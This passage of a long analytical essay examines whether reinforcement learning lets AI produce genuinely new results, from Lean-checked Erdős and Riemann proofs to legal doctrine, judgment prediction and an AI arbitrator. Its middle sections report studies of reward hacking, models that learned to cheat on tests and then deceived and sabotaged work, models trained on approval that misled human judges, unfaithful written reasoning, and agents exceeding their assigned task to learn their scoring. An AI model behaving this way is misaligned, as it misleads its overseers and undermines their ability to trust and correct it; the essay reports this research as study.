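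Whether the model had that ability all along depends partly on what counts as having it. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries. "The base model could already do it" therefore has to mean that it could do it in a practical number of tries, and by that standard the ten-step solution is new.

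*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on the base model: training mostly sharpens what the model can already do, but may add something on problems at the edge of its ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that models may learn to combine existing skills, but that it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supported the sceptics, finding that RLVR changed which answers a model gave but not how the model internally represented arithmetic errors. That is a narrow test, and a model might combine old skills in new ways without changing how it represents a wrong sum.

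Bringing out an ability a model already has can matter as much to its users as adding a new one. A mathematician with a proof verifier can let a model try 256 times and keep an answer that passes. A court has no such checker and would have to choose among the 256 draft judgments itself, so a model that decided correctly 1% of the time would be useless to it, whatever its pass@256.

### New results in mathematics

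A correct proof is not a new result if somebody has already published it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists Erdős's problems, had marked them "open" only because he did not know of a solution.

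The evidence is much better now, largely because of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A mathematician or a model writes every step in code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts Lean's literal checking with the statistical workings of a language model. Several people have written independent versions of the kernel in different programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

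The research organisation Epoch AI used Lean to build a test from unsolved problems. According to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered both difficult and important. A human who solved one could expect to publish the solution in a good journal. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

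Epoch AI also let Astra make further attempts, often with more money. These did not count towards its score, but they show how much the results varied:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

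Astra failed every time on the remaining problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Someone who tried problem 548 only once could easily have concluded that Astra couldn't solve it, which is the reason for measuring pass@k.

These five solutions are new results. Lean accepted the proofs, so they are sound. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that none of the models it tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June. Astra had no internet access during its attempts, only a collection of mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It could still have combined ideas from those papers, as human mathematicians do.

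It is harder to say how much of this is due to RLVR. Models like Astra learn from a great deal of published mathematics before they are trained against a checker, and Astra could also keep revising its work until a proof passed or the budget ran out. A checker can therefore help in training, by rewarding good answers, and in use, by rejecting bad ones. Checking answers in use would produce some new results even if Yue and colleagues were right that RLVR adds no ability, because a model that finds a proof only once in a thousand tries can still succeed if a program can recognise the proof.

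By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. That count includes solutions found with or without AI, but many came from a single release by OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of the computing that its ChatGPT Pro service uses. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the results.

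OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, leaving 719. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, so more than half still depended on human readers to check them.

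Writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the original proof could cite. The lack of a Lean version is therefore only weak evidence that a proof is wrong.

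The largest claims concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. In September, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a model had solved the problem about fluid motion. In October it claimed a proof that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics is mathematically sound, which is half of another problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster published a separate paper on fluid motion.

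This was the position in late November 2026:

| Claim | What has been verified | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Five Erdős problems (Astra) | all five proofs, in Lean | mathematicians' view of their importance |
| OpenAI's 719 manuscripts | about 42% of the main results had a Lean version in October | the others need expert readers |
| Fluid motion (OpenAI) | a proof in Lean | the written proof differs from it |
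| Yang–Mills theory, first half (OpenAI) | a proof in Lean, which five physicists matched to the problem | the written proof is unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | the statement and the proof, by several independent programs | an explanation that people can follow |
| Fluid motion (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | nothing yet outside the team | the whole proof |

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough check. It runs to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, because experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two programs had also confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers had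 accepted the proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), formal recognition will take longer because the Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The Riemann hypothesis also implies one of OpenAI's October claims, that a certain function is never zero in a particular region. That claim is now true whether or not OpenAI's argument for it is sound.

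Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a version of the problem he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He wrote that he was not yet an expert in those parts, and that his own summary of them might make no sense. The proof is certainly new, but it is a joint result, so it is weaker evidence than the Erdős solutions that a model can produce a new proof by itself.

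Software can certify a proof without confirming the explanation that comes with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid motion did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists who accepted the Lean proof for Yang–Mills theory said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. Mathematicians can accept this gap for a while, because the theorem is true either way. A court would find it much harder, because a losing party appeals against the reasons in the judgment, and those reasons would not be what produced the result.

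### Behaviour that nobody wanted

Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, and people can get that statement wrong. For example, nobody knows whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose a researcher who wants a proof of this mistakenly asks for pairs that differ by *at most* 2. Any prime paired with itself then qualifies, because the difference is zero. The checker would give a model that submitted this proof a 1, and RLVR would make similar answers more likely. Training can't distinguish a brilliant answer from one that exploits a mistake in the question, because both get the same score. Researchers call exploiting such mistakes *reward hacking*.

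Training can also go wrong when the checker is correct. In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end.

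The program could still run and jump well, but it was heading for the wrong thing. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as several rules fitted all five of the tribunal's decisions on late claims. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system learns an aim that matches the designers' aim in training but differs from it elsewhere. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common, but designers can only do that if they notice that the two aims coincide.

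A tribunal's designers could easily miss such a coincidence. Suppose they reward a system for admitting late claims from people who were really ill, and every ill claimant in the training data had sent a doctor's letter. The system may learn to look for the letter. It will then score perfectly until hospitals start sending their records straight to the tribunal, and then it will refuse people who were in intensive care.

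Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on tasks that seem unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. In a comparison experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not turn hostile, even though the code was just as insecure.

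Betley and colleagues trained the model to copy examples, without a checker, but later work found the same effect with rewards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that rewarding a model for bad answers on a narrow topic could make it behave badly more widely, and that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo this. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. As it learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people and to sabotage work in unrelated tests. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider bad behaviour disappeared.

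One explanation for both comparisons is that the model had learned a general idea of what sort of assistant would act this way. Secretly giving people unsafe code suggests that an assistant is untrustworthy in other ways, but supplying the same code for a lesson does not. If so, a ministry that trained a model on one kind of case would need to test it on others too. For example, training it to copy judges who quietly bent the rules for landlords might affect how it handled asylum claims.

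METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had acted far beyond their assigned task during a test, apparently mainly to learn how they were scored.

Goal misgeneralisation comes closer to a changed standard than anything Samuel's program or the risk scores did, because the system pursues something other than what its designers wanted. But the program in the video game had never learned the aim "get the coin", so it could not have replaced it, and the reward for the coin stayed the same throughout. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o started out with better standards but lost them because researchers trained it again on bad examples. A judge who overrules a precedent knows what it requires and gives reasons for rejecting it, and neither system did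 anything like this.

### No checker for a new legal doctrine

Lean can check whether a proof is correct because mathematicians agree on the rules of proof in advance. Lawyers have no comparable agreement on what makes a new doctrine correct. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue on. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who use its products. Much of the modern law of negligence grew out of that decision, but when the judges made it, no program could have determined whether it was correct.

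Designers would have to use a stand-in score to train a system to produce doctrines of this kind. Agreement with past rulings is the easiest to calculate, because the rulings already exist. But earlier British courts had mostly rejected claims like Mrs Donoghue's, so a system trained this way in 1931 would have lost marks for deciding in her favour. The score rewards applying settled law well and counts every departure from it, even a good one, as an error.

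Another option is to ask lawyers to read the system's judgments and reward the ones they approve of. Experts can recognise a good argument even if it is new, so this score at least allows for changes in the law. But the system may learn to win approval by other means. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions with known answers. They trained models on human approval and then asked people to judge the models' answers in a few minutes. The models got no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers than before. The researchers could detect this only because they knew which answers were right, and nobody would know whether a new legal doctrine was right.

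Replacing the lawyers with a language model would make the scoring cheaper, but the system would then learn whatever that model rewards, which could include habits like the formalism GPT-4o showed in the war crimes appeal. Designers could also wait to see which doctrines later courts adopt. That is probably the best test the law has, but it can take decades, while RLVR needs thousands of scores in a single training run.

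Some parts of legal work do have a checker. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, that a quotation is accurate, or that a claimant filed within 28 days. If someone translates a tax statute into formal rules, a program could also verify an exemption that no lawyer had noticed. RLVR might well produce such new results, and a court could rely on the logic as much as mathematicians rely on Lean.

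It could not rely on the translation in the same way. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and experts had agreed on it long before anyone had a proof. In a hard case, the parties usually disagree about what the statement should be. Two opposing lawyers could encode the ban on vehicles in the park differently, one counting roller skates as vehicles and the other not, and the checker would accept both of their proofs.

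## Predicting judgments and changing the law

The easiest way to score a legal answer is to check whether it agrees with past court decisions. According to McBride's *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, researchers have trained systems on such decisions since at least 1974, when Mackaay and Robillard used machine learning to predict judgments. These systems clearly learn unwritten rules. It is less clear what they do when a court overrules an earlier decision, the nearest thing in law to a changed standard. It is also less clear whether a legal system that relied on them could still change its law.

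### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, used 584 of its judgments: 250 about torture and inhuman treatment, 80 about fair trials, and 254 about private and family life. In each group, the Court had found a violation in half the cases, so guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

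The researchers removed the part of each judgment that announces the outcome. They then measured how often common words and short phrases appeared in the rest, and grouped related phrases into topics. Their model gave each phrase or topic a weight and added up the results, much as Samuel's program scored a checkers position. It predicted the outcome correctly in 79% of cases on average.

The section on the facts of the case was the best predictor. Aletras and colleagues thought this fitted legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts and less to legal rules. But a formalist's decisions would depend on the facts too. A judge who mechanically applied the ban on vehicles in the park would still need to know whether the defendant had driven one there.

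The main problem with the 79% figure is that the Court itself wrote the facts used to make the predictions. The researchers had no access to the original applications or the lawyers' briefs, so they used the summary in the published judgment, which the Court finishes once it knows who has won. If a prisoner complains about his cell, a court that has decided in his favour may describe the damp and overcrowding at length, while one that has decided against him may mention them briefly and dwell on his visits to the doctor. A model could learn to recognise the outcome from how the Court describes the facts.

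Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but replied that the Court mostly takes its facts from national courts and has to present them neutrally, and that the parties seldom dispute them. The Court is therefore unlikely to leave out anything crucial. However, a statistical model can use much smaller differences, such as the number of words about damp, which neither party would bother to dispute.

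Medvedeva's *Tomorrow's Decisions Today* avoided the problem by using press releases that the Court publishes about some cases in the week before it tries them. But even a model given only earlier documents is trained on an unusual group of cases. In 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. It does not report the rejected applications, so a model trained on its judgments has no data from the stage at which most applicants lose.

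The order of the cases also matters. Researchers often test a model on randomly selected cases, so it may learn from a 2014 judgment and then "predict" one from 2009. A later model of the same court, which covered nine articles of the Convention, averaged 75% accuracy on a mixture of years. Its average fell to between 58% and 68% when it predicted later cases from earlier ones. Changes in the law may explain part of the drop, though the kinds of complaint that reach the Court change too.

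*Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions made by the European Court of Human Rights* (O'Sullivan and Beel, 2019) reported 68.83% accuracy across twelve articles on a more realistic set of cases. Always predicting whichever outcome had been most common in the past was right about 87% of the time. The Court finds a violation in most of the cases it decides, so this rule can be more accurate than a model that uses the text of each case. Aletras and colleagues prevented the rule from doing well by using a balanced sample, but the Court's real caseload is not balanced.

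### Predicting the US Supreme Court and individual judges

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman avoided both timing problems in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017). They used information available before each decision, such as the subject of the case and the court it came from, and predicted each case only from earlier ones. Their model combined the predictions of many decision trees. In 70.2% of about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, it correctly predicted whether the Court would reverse the lower court. It also correctly predicted 71.9% of the justices' individual votes. Over the last century of that period, it did nearly 5% better than a simple rule based on the most common outcomes.

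That is a modest improvement for a complicated model, but people may not do much better. Legal Futures' *The robot judge* mentions a 2004 comparison in which a statistical model correctly predicted 75% of Supreme Court cases and leading academics 59%. Neither model used the legal arguments. Someone can therefore predict a court's decisions fairly well without knowing which argument should win, which a judge has to know.

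Models can also learn from who is judging. The model that covered nine articles of the Convention averaged 65% accuracy when its only input was the judges' surnames. The judge from the accused state always sits on the case, so the surnames reveal which country is accused, and some countries lose more often than others. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges' personalities decide cases.

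*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) looked for differences between judges in French appeals about where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors that a judge may consider but does not specify how much each should count. The data contained 18,937 rulings from 2007 to 2017, of which 67% placed the child with the mother, 22% with the father, and the rest with both. Zambrano used a language model to extract the facts from each judgment, then trained conventional prediction models on those facts. One general model was trained on rulings by many judges, and separate models were each trained on the rulings of a single judge.

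The best single-judge model scored 92.85% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The general model scored 82.63%, although it had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The single-judge models did not work well on other judges' rulings. Zambrano concludes that a judge's identity measurably affects the outcome.

The 92.85% is the best result, not the average. The judges also sat in different parts of France and heard different families, so some of the patterns may reflect differences between the cases rather than the judges. Still, the study suggests that many judges have unwritten rules, and that a general model combines them. If a court used the general model to decide appeals, it would treat families more consistently, but it would be applying a kind of average rule that no judge or legislator had chosen.

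### Two hundred rulings and one reversal

An average of past rulings is a particularly poor guide just after the law has changed. A simple predictor might count how courts have decided a certain type of claim and predict the more common result. Suppose it has 200 rulings on record, all for defendants, and a higher court then reverses the rule and finds for a claimant. Every lower court must now do the same, but the predictor will still favor defendants because its record contains only one ruling under the new rule.

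| What happens | Rulings for defendants | Rulings for claimants | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reversal | 200 | 0 | defendant wins |
| The higher court reverses the rule | 200 | 1 | defendant wins |
| Human judges then decide 199 more claims | 200 | 200 | tie |
| They decide one more | 200 | 201 | claimant wins |
| The system decides those 200 claims instead | 400 | 1 | defendant wins |

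The prediction changes only after 201 contrary rulings. If 20 such claims reach the courts each year, the predictor will be wrong for about ten years after the reversal. A lawyer who knows about the new precedent can ignore the prediction during that time. But if the system decides the claims itself and learns from its own rulings, each mistaken ruling reinforces the old prediction, so the prediction never changes.

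Appeals to human judges would help only if enough people used them. Suppose every appeal succeeds and the record keeps the corrected result. The prediction never changes if half or fewer of the losing claimants appeal. If 60% appeal, every 100 new claims add 60 rulings for claimants and 40 for defendants, and the prediction changes after nearly 1,000 claims.

The designers could count only the latest 50 rulings, so that 26 contrary rulings would be enough for a majority if human judges were deciding the cases. But if the system decides them, this change makes things worse, because the reversal drops out of the count after 50 more of the system's own rulings.

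A better solution is to give a higher court's decision priority over any number of lower-court decisions. This works immediately, but only because the designers have written the doctrine of precedent into the specification. That priority doesn't follow from the rulings themselves because, as McBride puts it, "there is no hierarchy in training data".

Real predictors rarely count only identical cases, but they have a similar problem. A model that has learned from decades of judgments to associate certain words with a win for the defendant will keep doing so until someone retrains it, and even then most of its training data may be old judgments. Slides published by the Council of Europe about Aletras and colleagues' study list changes in the data and in legislation among the limitations of such models.

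A language model can do better, because a user can put the new precedent in the prompt. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed the precedent it was given without retraining. But a model also needs to recognise when one decision has displaced another. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this with 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. The models did worse on older cases, and on complex questions they sometimes gave answers that were impossible given the dates.

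Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but even a model that made none would only be applying a change in the law that somebody else had made.

### What the judges added in *Donoghue v Stevenson*

The case of the snail in the ginger beer shows what such a change involves. One of the precedents against Mrs Donoghue's claim was *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), in which a court refused to let an injured coach driver sue the man responsible for maintaining the coach, because the two had no contract. In 1929, a Scottish appeal court rejected claims by people who said they had found mice in their ginger beer.

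But the materials for the opposite answer also existed:

| Part of the new rule | What already existed | What the majority did |
|---|---|---|
| A maker can be liable to someone who did not buy the product | *George v Skivington* (1869), about a harmful hair wash, and *MacPherson v Buick* (New York, 1916), about a car with a defective wheel | preferred these to the cases on the other side |
| One general test for when people owe each other care | a very broad test that one judge proposed in *Heaven v Pender* (1883) and his two colleagues declined to adopt | restated it more narrowly |
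| The idea of a neighbour | the Gospel of Luke, where a lawyer asks "who is my neighbour?" | Lord Atkin defined neighbours as people one should foresee being closely and directly affected |
| Legal force | nothing | made the rule binding on lower courts |

The idea that manufacturers should be careful was already there when Lord Atkin chose a weak line of cases over a stronger one and found a principle that explained why the weaker line was right. Lord Buckmaster, who dissented, knew the same cases and wanted courts never to rely on *George v Skivington* again. He worried that if courts extended liability one step beyond the contract, nothing would stop them from extending it fifty.

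A language model could plausibly have done some of this work. It can find an old minority opinion, notice a similar case from New York and suggest a principle that connects them. AlphaZero and the Erdős proofs suggest that recombining existing material can produce something new. But the law has no automatic way to check whether Atkin or Buckmaster had the better argument, and a model asked to write both judgments would presumably have done so.

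Asking a current model to decide *Donoghue v Stevenson* would prove very little, because its training data must include many discussions of the case. A fairer test needs a model trained on nothing written after 1931. Such models are becoming available. A group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth has announced Ranke-4B, a family of small language models trained only on text from before fixed dates, including 1929 and 1946.

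Researchers could give the 1929 model the facts and both sides' arguments and see how it rules. They would need to run it many times, since one judgment for Mrs Donoghue among 200 could be luck. They would also need to vary the instructions, because a model told to follow precedent might well rule differently from one told to do justice. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a landmark case. The results would be good evidence about whether a model can produce a new legal rule, though a model that small might fail because it can't follow a legal argument.

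Even if an AI judge found for Mrs Donoghue, it might not have changed its standard. If it was told to "decide according to existing precedent" but found for her because it considered the precedents unjust, it replaced the test it was given. If it was told to "depart from precedent where justice requires it", the same judgment followed its instructions.

Human courts also have rules about when they may change the law. In 1898 the House of Lords held that its own earlier decisions bound it, but in 1966 it announced that it would depart from them "when it appears right to do so". When the Lords later overruled one of their decisions, they used a power that the legal system already recognised to change a legal rule. Designers could give a machine a similar power, and using it would then be within the machine's specification.

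### Would machine judging freeze the law?

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, expects machines to decide many routine cases, but he thinks people will remain crucial to developing legal principles as society changes. Vos (2025) told a conference in Durham that the law's development might be "stultified if machines took all the decisions". He pointed out that many legal questions have more than one right answer, and asked what would happen if two machines gave opposite answers.

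Vos (2026) put it more cautiously in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, saying that machines will "probably" be unable to develop the law for humanity's benefit as human judges can. He gave little argument for this. In a lecture two weeks later, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) said that human judges would surely still be needed for final appeals about people's basic legal rights. If humans do keep deciding those appeals, machines will not make all the decisions, and the situation he warned about in Durham will not arise in that form.

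One reply to Vos's worry is that most judges seldom make new law. The overruling study contains 236 pairs of cases from the US Supreme Court, which has decided some 28,000 cases. This suggests that even the Supreme Court overrules itself in fewer than one case in a hundred. Trial judges cannot overrule a higher court. On this view, a machine that handled parking fines and unpaid invoices would not hinder the development of the law.

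This reply is right about most individual cases but takes too little account of how a new rule reaches the top court. Mrs Donoghue was a shop assistant with a claim for £500. The first judge let her case go ahead, and an appeal court then threw it out because of the decision about the mice. If a machine had rejected the claim at the start and she had been unable to afford an appeal, the House of Lords would never have heard it. Trial judges also distinguish precedents, and a higher court can see from a series of small exceptions that a rule no longer works.

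A predictor can have this effect without deciding anything. McBride argues that such systems influence the advice lawyers give and the actions people take. If every predictor in 1928 had given Mrs Donoghue a 3% chance, a sensible solicitor might have advised her not to spend money on a claim. Aletras and colleagues suggested that the Strasbourg court could use predictions to prioritise cases where a violation seems very likely. This might reduce delays for people with strong claims under existing law, but someone with a new kind of claim would probably wait longer.

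Predictions can also help the law change. Aletras and colleagues hoped that a faster court would encourage people put off by delays to bring cases. Zambrano's models could help a parent show that two judges treat similar families differently, and an appeal court might then resolve the difference. Whether prediction slows legal change therefore depends a good deal on who uses it and for what.

Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, is more worried about what happens to the training data. In *Artificial Reason and Algorithmic Process* (Sharp, 2025), she warned that if AI judgments become part of case law and later models learn from them, the result could be a "closed loop of recycled data". The last row of the table of rulings shows how this could happen. In *Without Fear or Favour* (Sharp, 2026), she said that models trained on historic legal material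 may reproduce historic inequities, and that courts could drift towards standardised decisions.

Developers can break the loop by labelling machine rulings and leaving them out of the training data. This works as long as human judges keep deciding enough cases of the same type. If machines decide nearly all small housing disputes, for instance, the human examples will get older every year, and developers will have to choose between old human rulings and newer machine ones.

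Language models also learn from many texts other than judgments, so they can pick up changes in social attitudes that have not yet reached the courts. This is a serious objection to the claim that a machine must be cut off from society. But a model that has picked up such a change does not necessarily act on it. The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments followed either the law or justice, depending on their instructions, while judges who develop the common law have to consider both at once.

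Using the same model everywhere could also remove useful disagreement. Zambrano's differences between judges are unfair to parents who get the wrong judge, but disagreement also lets courts try out alternatives. In Mrs Donoghue's case, the first judge, the appeal court and the House of Lords disagreed, and so did the Lords among themselves. If one model decided at every level, an appeal might only repeat the first answer. A country could use several models, but it would then need a way to decide between them, which was Vos's question in Durham.

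### The right result for the wrong kind of reason

Some critics would object to a machine judge even if it developed the law exactly as a good human judge would. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) imagines a monster that studies the patterns in existing texts and can predict, word for word, the judgment any human judge would have written. People let the monster do the judges' job. It orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why.

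According to Ebrahimi Afrouzi, the monster's only real explanation is that certain patterns of words tend to follow others. Tom wanted to know what justifies taking his money, and statistics about words are the wrong kind of answer. A human judge might give a bad justification, but it would at least be a justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that any AI that works by correlation has the same defect, however accurate it becomes. The objection would not apply if the monster predicted the stock market, because human economists rely on correlations too.

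This objection differs from the one about freezing the law. A perfect predictor of Lord Atkin would have produced the neighbour principle in 1932, because that is what he wrote. The monster's law would therefore change whenever the imagined human judge would have changed it. But the prediction would become harder to make sense of over time, because after fifty years without human judges it is unclear whose judgment the monster would be predicting.

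The monster's judgment would also contain Lord Atkin's reasons, so Tom could read them, criticise them and appeal against them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the monster did not decide on the basis of those reasons. There is some evidence of a similar gap in real models between the reasons they give and how they reach their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Sharp similarly says that an AI system asked to justify its answer generates a plausible explanation afterwards.

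Human judges may do this too, and nobody can inspect a judge's brain to find out. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that one can explain a human decision by its causes, for example by saying that judges are harsher before lunch, but he thinks a human judge can also offer reasons. The disagreement is over whether a system built from correlations could also respond to reasons, as a brain built from cells apparently can. His thought experiment does not settle this, because he stipulates that the monster can only match patterns. Experiments could test whether that is true of a particular trained model, for example by changing a legal argument in the file and checking whether the decision changes as it should.

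A broader version of the objection covers all of a judge's work. A judge has to question witnesses, understand what they mean, choose between interpretations and take responsibility for the choice, and a text that resembles a judgment does not prove that anyone has done these things. If this is correct, a language model can never become a judge just by writing better. The objection is stronger for trials than for appeals on a point of law, where the judges work mainly from documents and the parties have already argued over what those documents mean.

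The American law professor Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that people should judge the opinion and not its author. If a program diagnoses diseases reliably, patients should use it, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Likewise, he thinks a program is good enough to be a judge if experienced readers find its judicial opinions as persuasive as those of good human judges.

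Volokh's test is practical, and it puts the burden on critics to identify what is wrong with a judgment they would have admired if a person had signed it. But persuasiveness is a risky measure for a system that can learn to be persuasive without being right, as the models trained on human approval did. It is also a doubtful test of new law. A panel of judges in 1931 might well have found Lord Buckmaster's opinion more persuasive than Lord Atkin's, since most courts that had considered the question had taken Buckmaster's view.

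### Authority to change the law

A machine that passed Volokh's test and regularly proposed good new rules would still need authority to make them binding. Article 6 of the European Convention gives everyone the right to a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". A legislature could presumably establish a machine tribunal by law, but that would not make the tribunal independent.

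Vos thinks an AI probably does not qualify, though he can see both sides, partly because a machine's response depends entirely on its programming and training. He admits that people are also products of their upbringing and education, and then relies more on machines' inability to feel mercy or sympathy. That inability has little to do with independence, since an unsympathetic judge can still be independent, though it may be a good reason to want human judges.

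Sharp's argument about independence is stronger. She worries that courts could come to depend on a few commercial systems that their owners update invisibly. Suppose a company adjusts its model to make it more polite, and this also makes it reject claims against manufacturers. The law would have changed in practice for everyone in the country, perhaps overnight. No court would have given reasons, and the company's engineers might not know. When the House of Lords changed the law in 1932, five named judges gave their opinions in public, and Parliament could have reversed their decision.

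A machine without authority to overrule a precedent could still help change the law by reporting that the precedent seems wrong. Human judges in lower courts have long done this. In 1951, three federal judges in Kansas heard *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which Black families challenged racially segregated schools. The judges found that segregation harmed Black children, but they ruled against the families because the Supreme Court had approved "separate but equal" facilities in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896. When the Supreme Court ruled for the families three years later, it quoted the judges' finding.

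## The AI arbitrator and the rules for systems that change

The three Kansas judges stated their view of the precedent and left the final decision to a higher court. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs private dispute resolution, similarly leaves the final decision to a human when its software drafts one. In arbitration, the parties agree to have a neutral person decide their dispute instead of a court, and courts will normally enforce the decision, known as an award. The association's AI Arbitrator, launched in November 2025, reads both sides' documents and drafts the award. A human arbitrator can change anything in the draft before signing it.

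The PSA has kept the same points since 2013, but the AI Arbitrator changes while people are using it. The association can correct mistakes this way, but two people with the same claim may get drafts from different versions.

### Which disputes it takes

The system first handled construction disputes between two parties willing to rely on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) pointed out that this excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the system is now also available for other commercial disputes. The association's July 2026 *Release Notes* limit it to claims for money and exclude binding awards in California.

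Reports differ on whether claims are limited in size. *AI Arbitrator Is Paving the Way for the Future of Dispute Resolution*, a guide by the law firm Hinckley Allen, implies a threshold of $25,000. Travers Smith, another law firm, wrote that the American Arbitration Association planned to take higher-value disputes in 2026, which suggests that it started with small ones. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, contain no limit. They set a flat fee of $2,500, so a claimant would pay half the value of a $5,000 claim but only 1% of a $250,000 claim.

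### From filing to award

A case without a counterclaim goes through these stages under the rules:

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | the claimant describes the dispute, names a sum and pays the fee | – |
| Response | the other party accepts the process or declines it | 10 business days |
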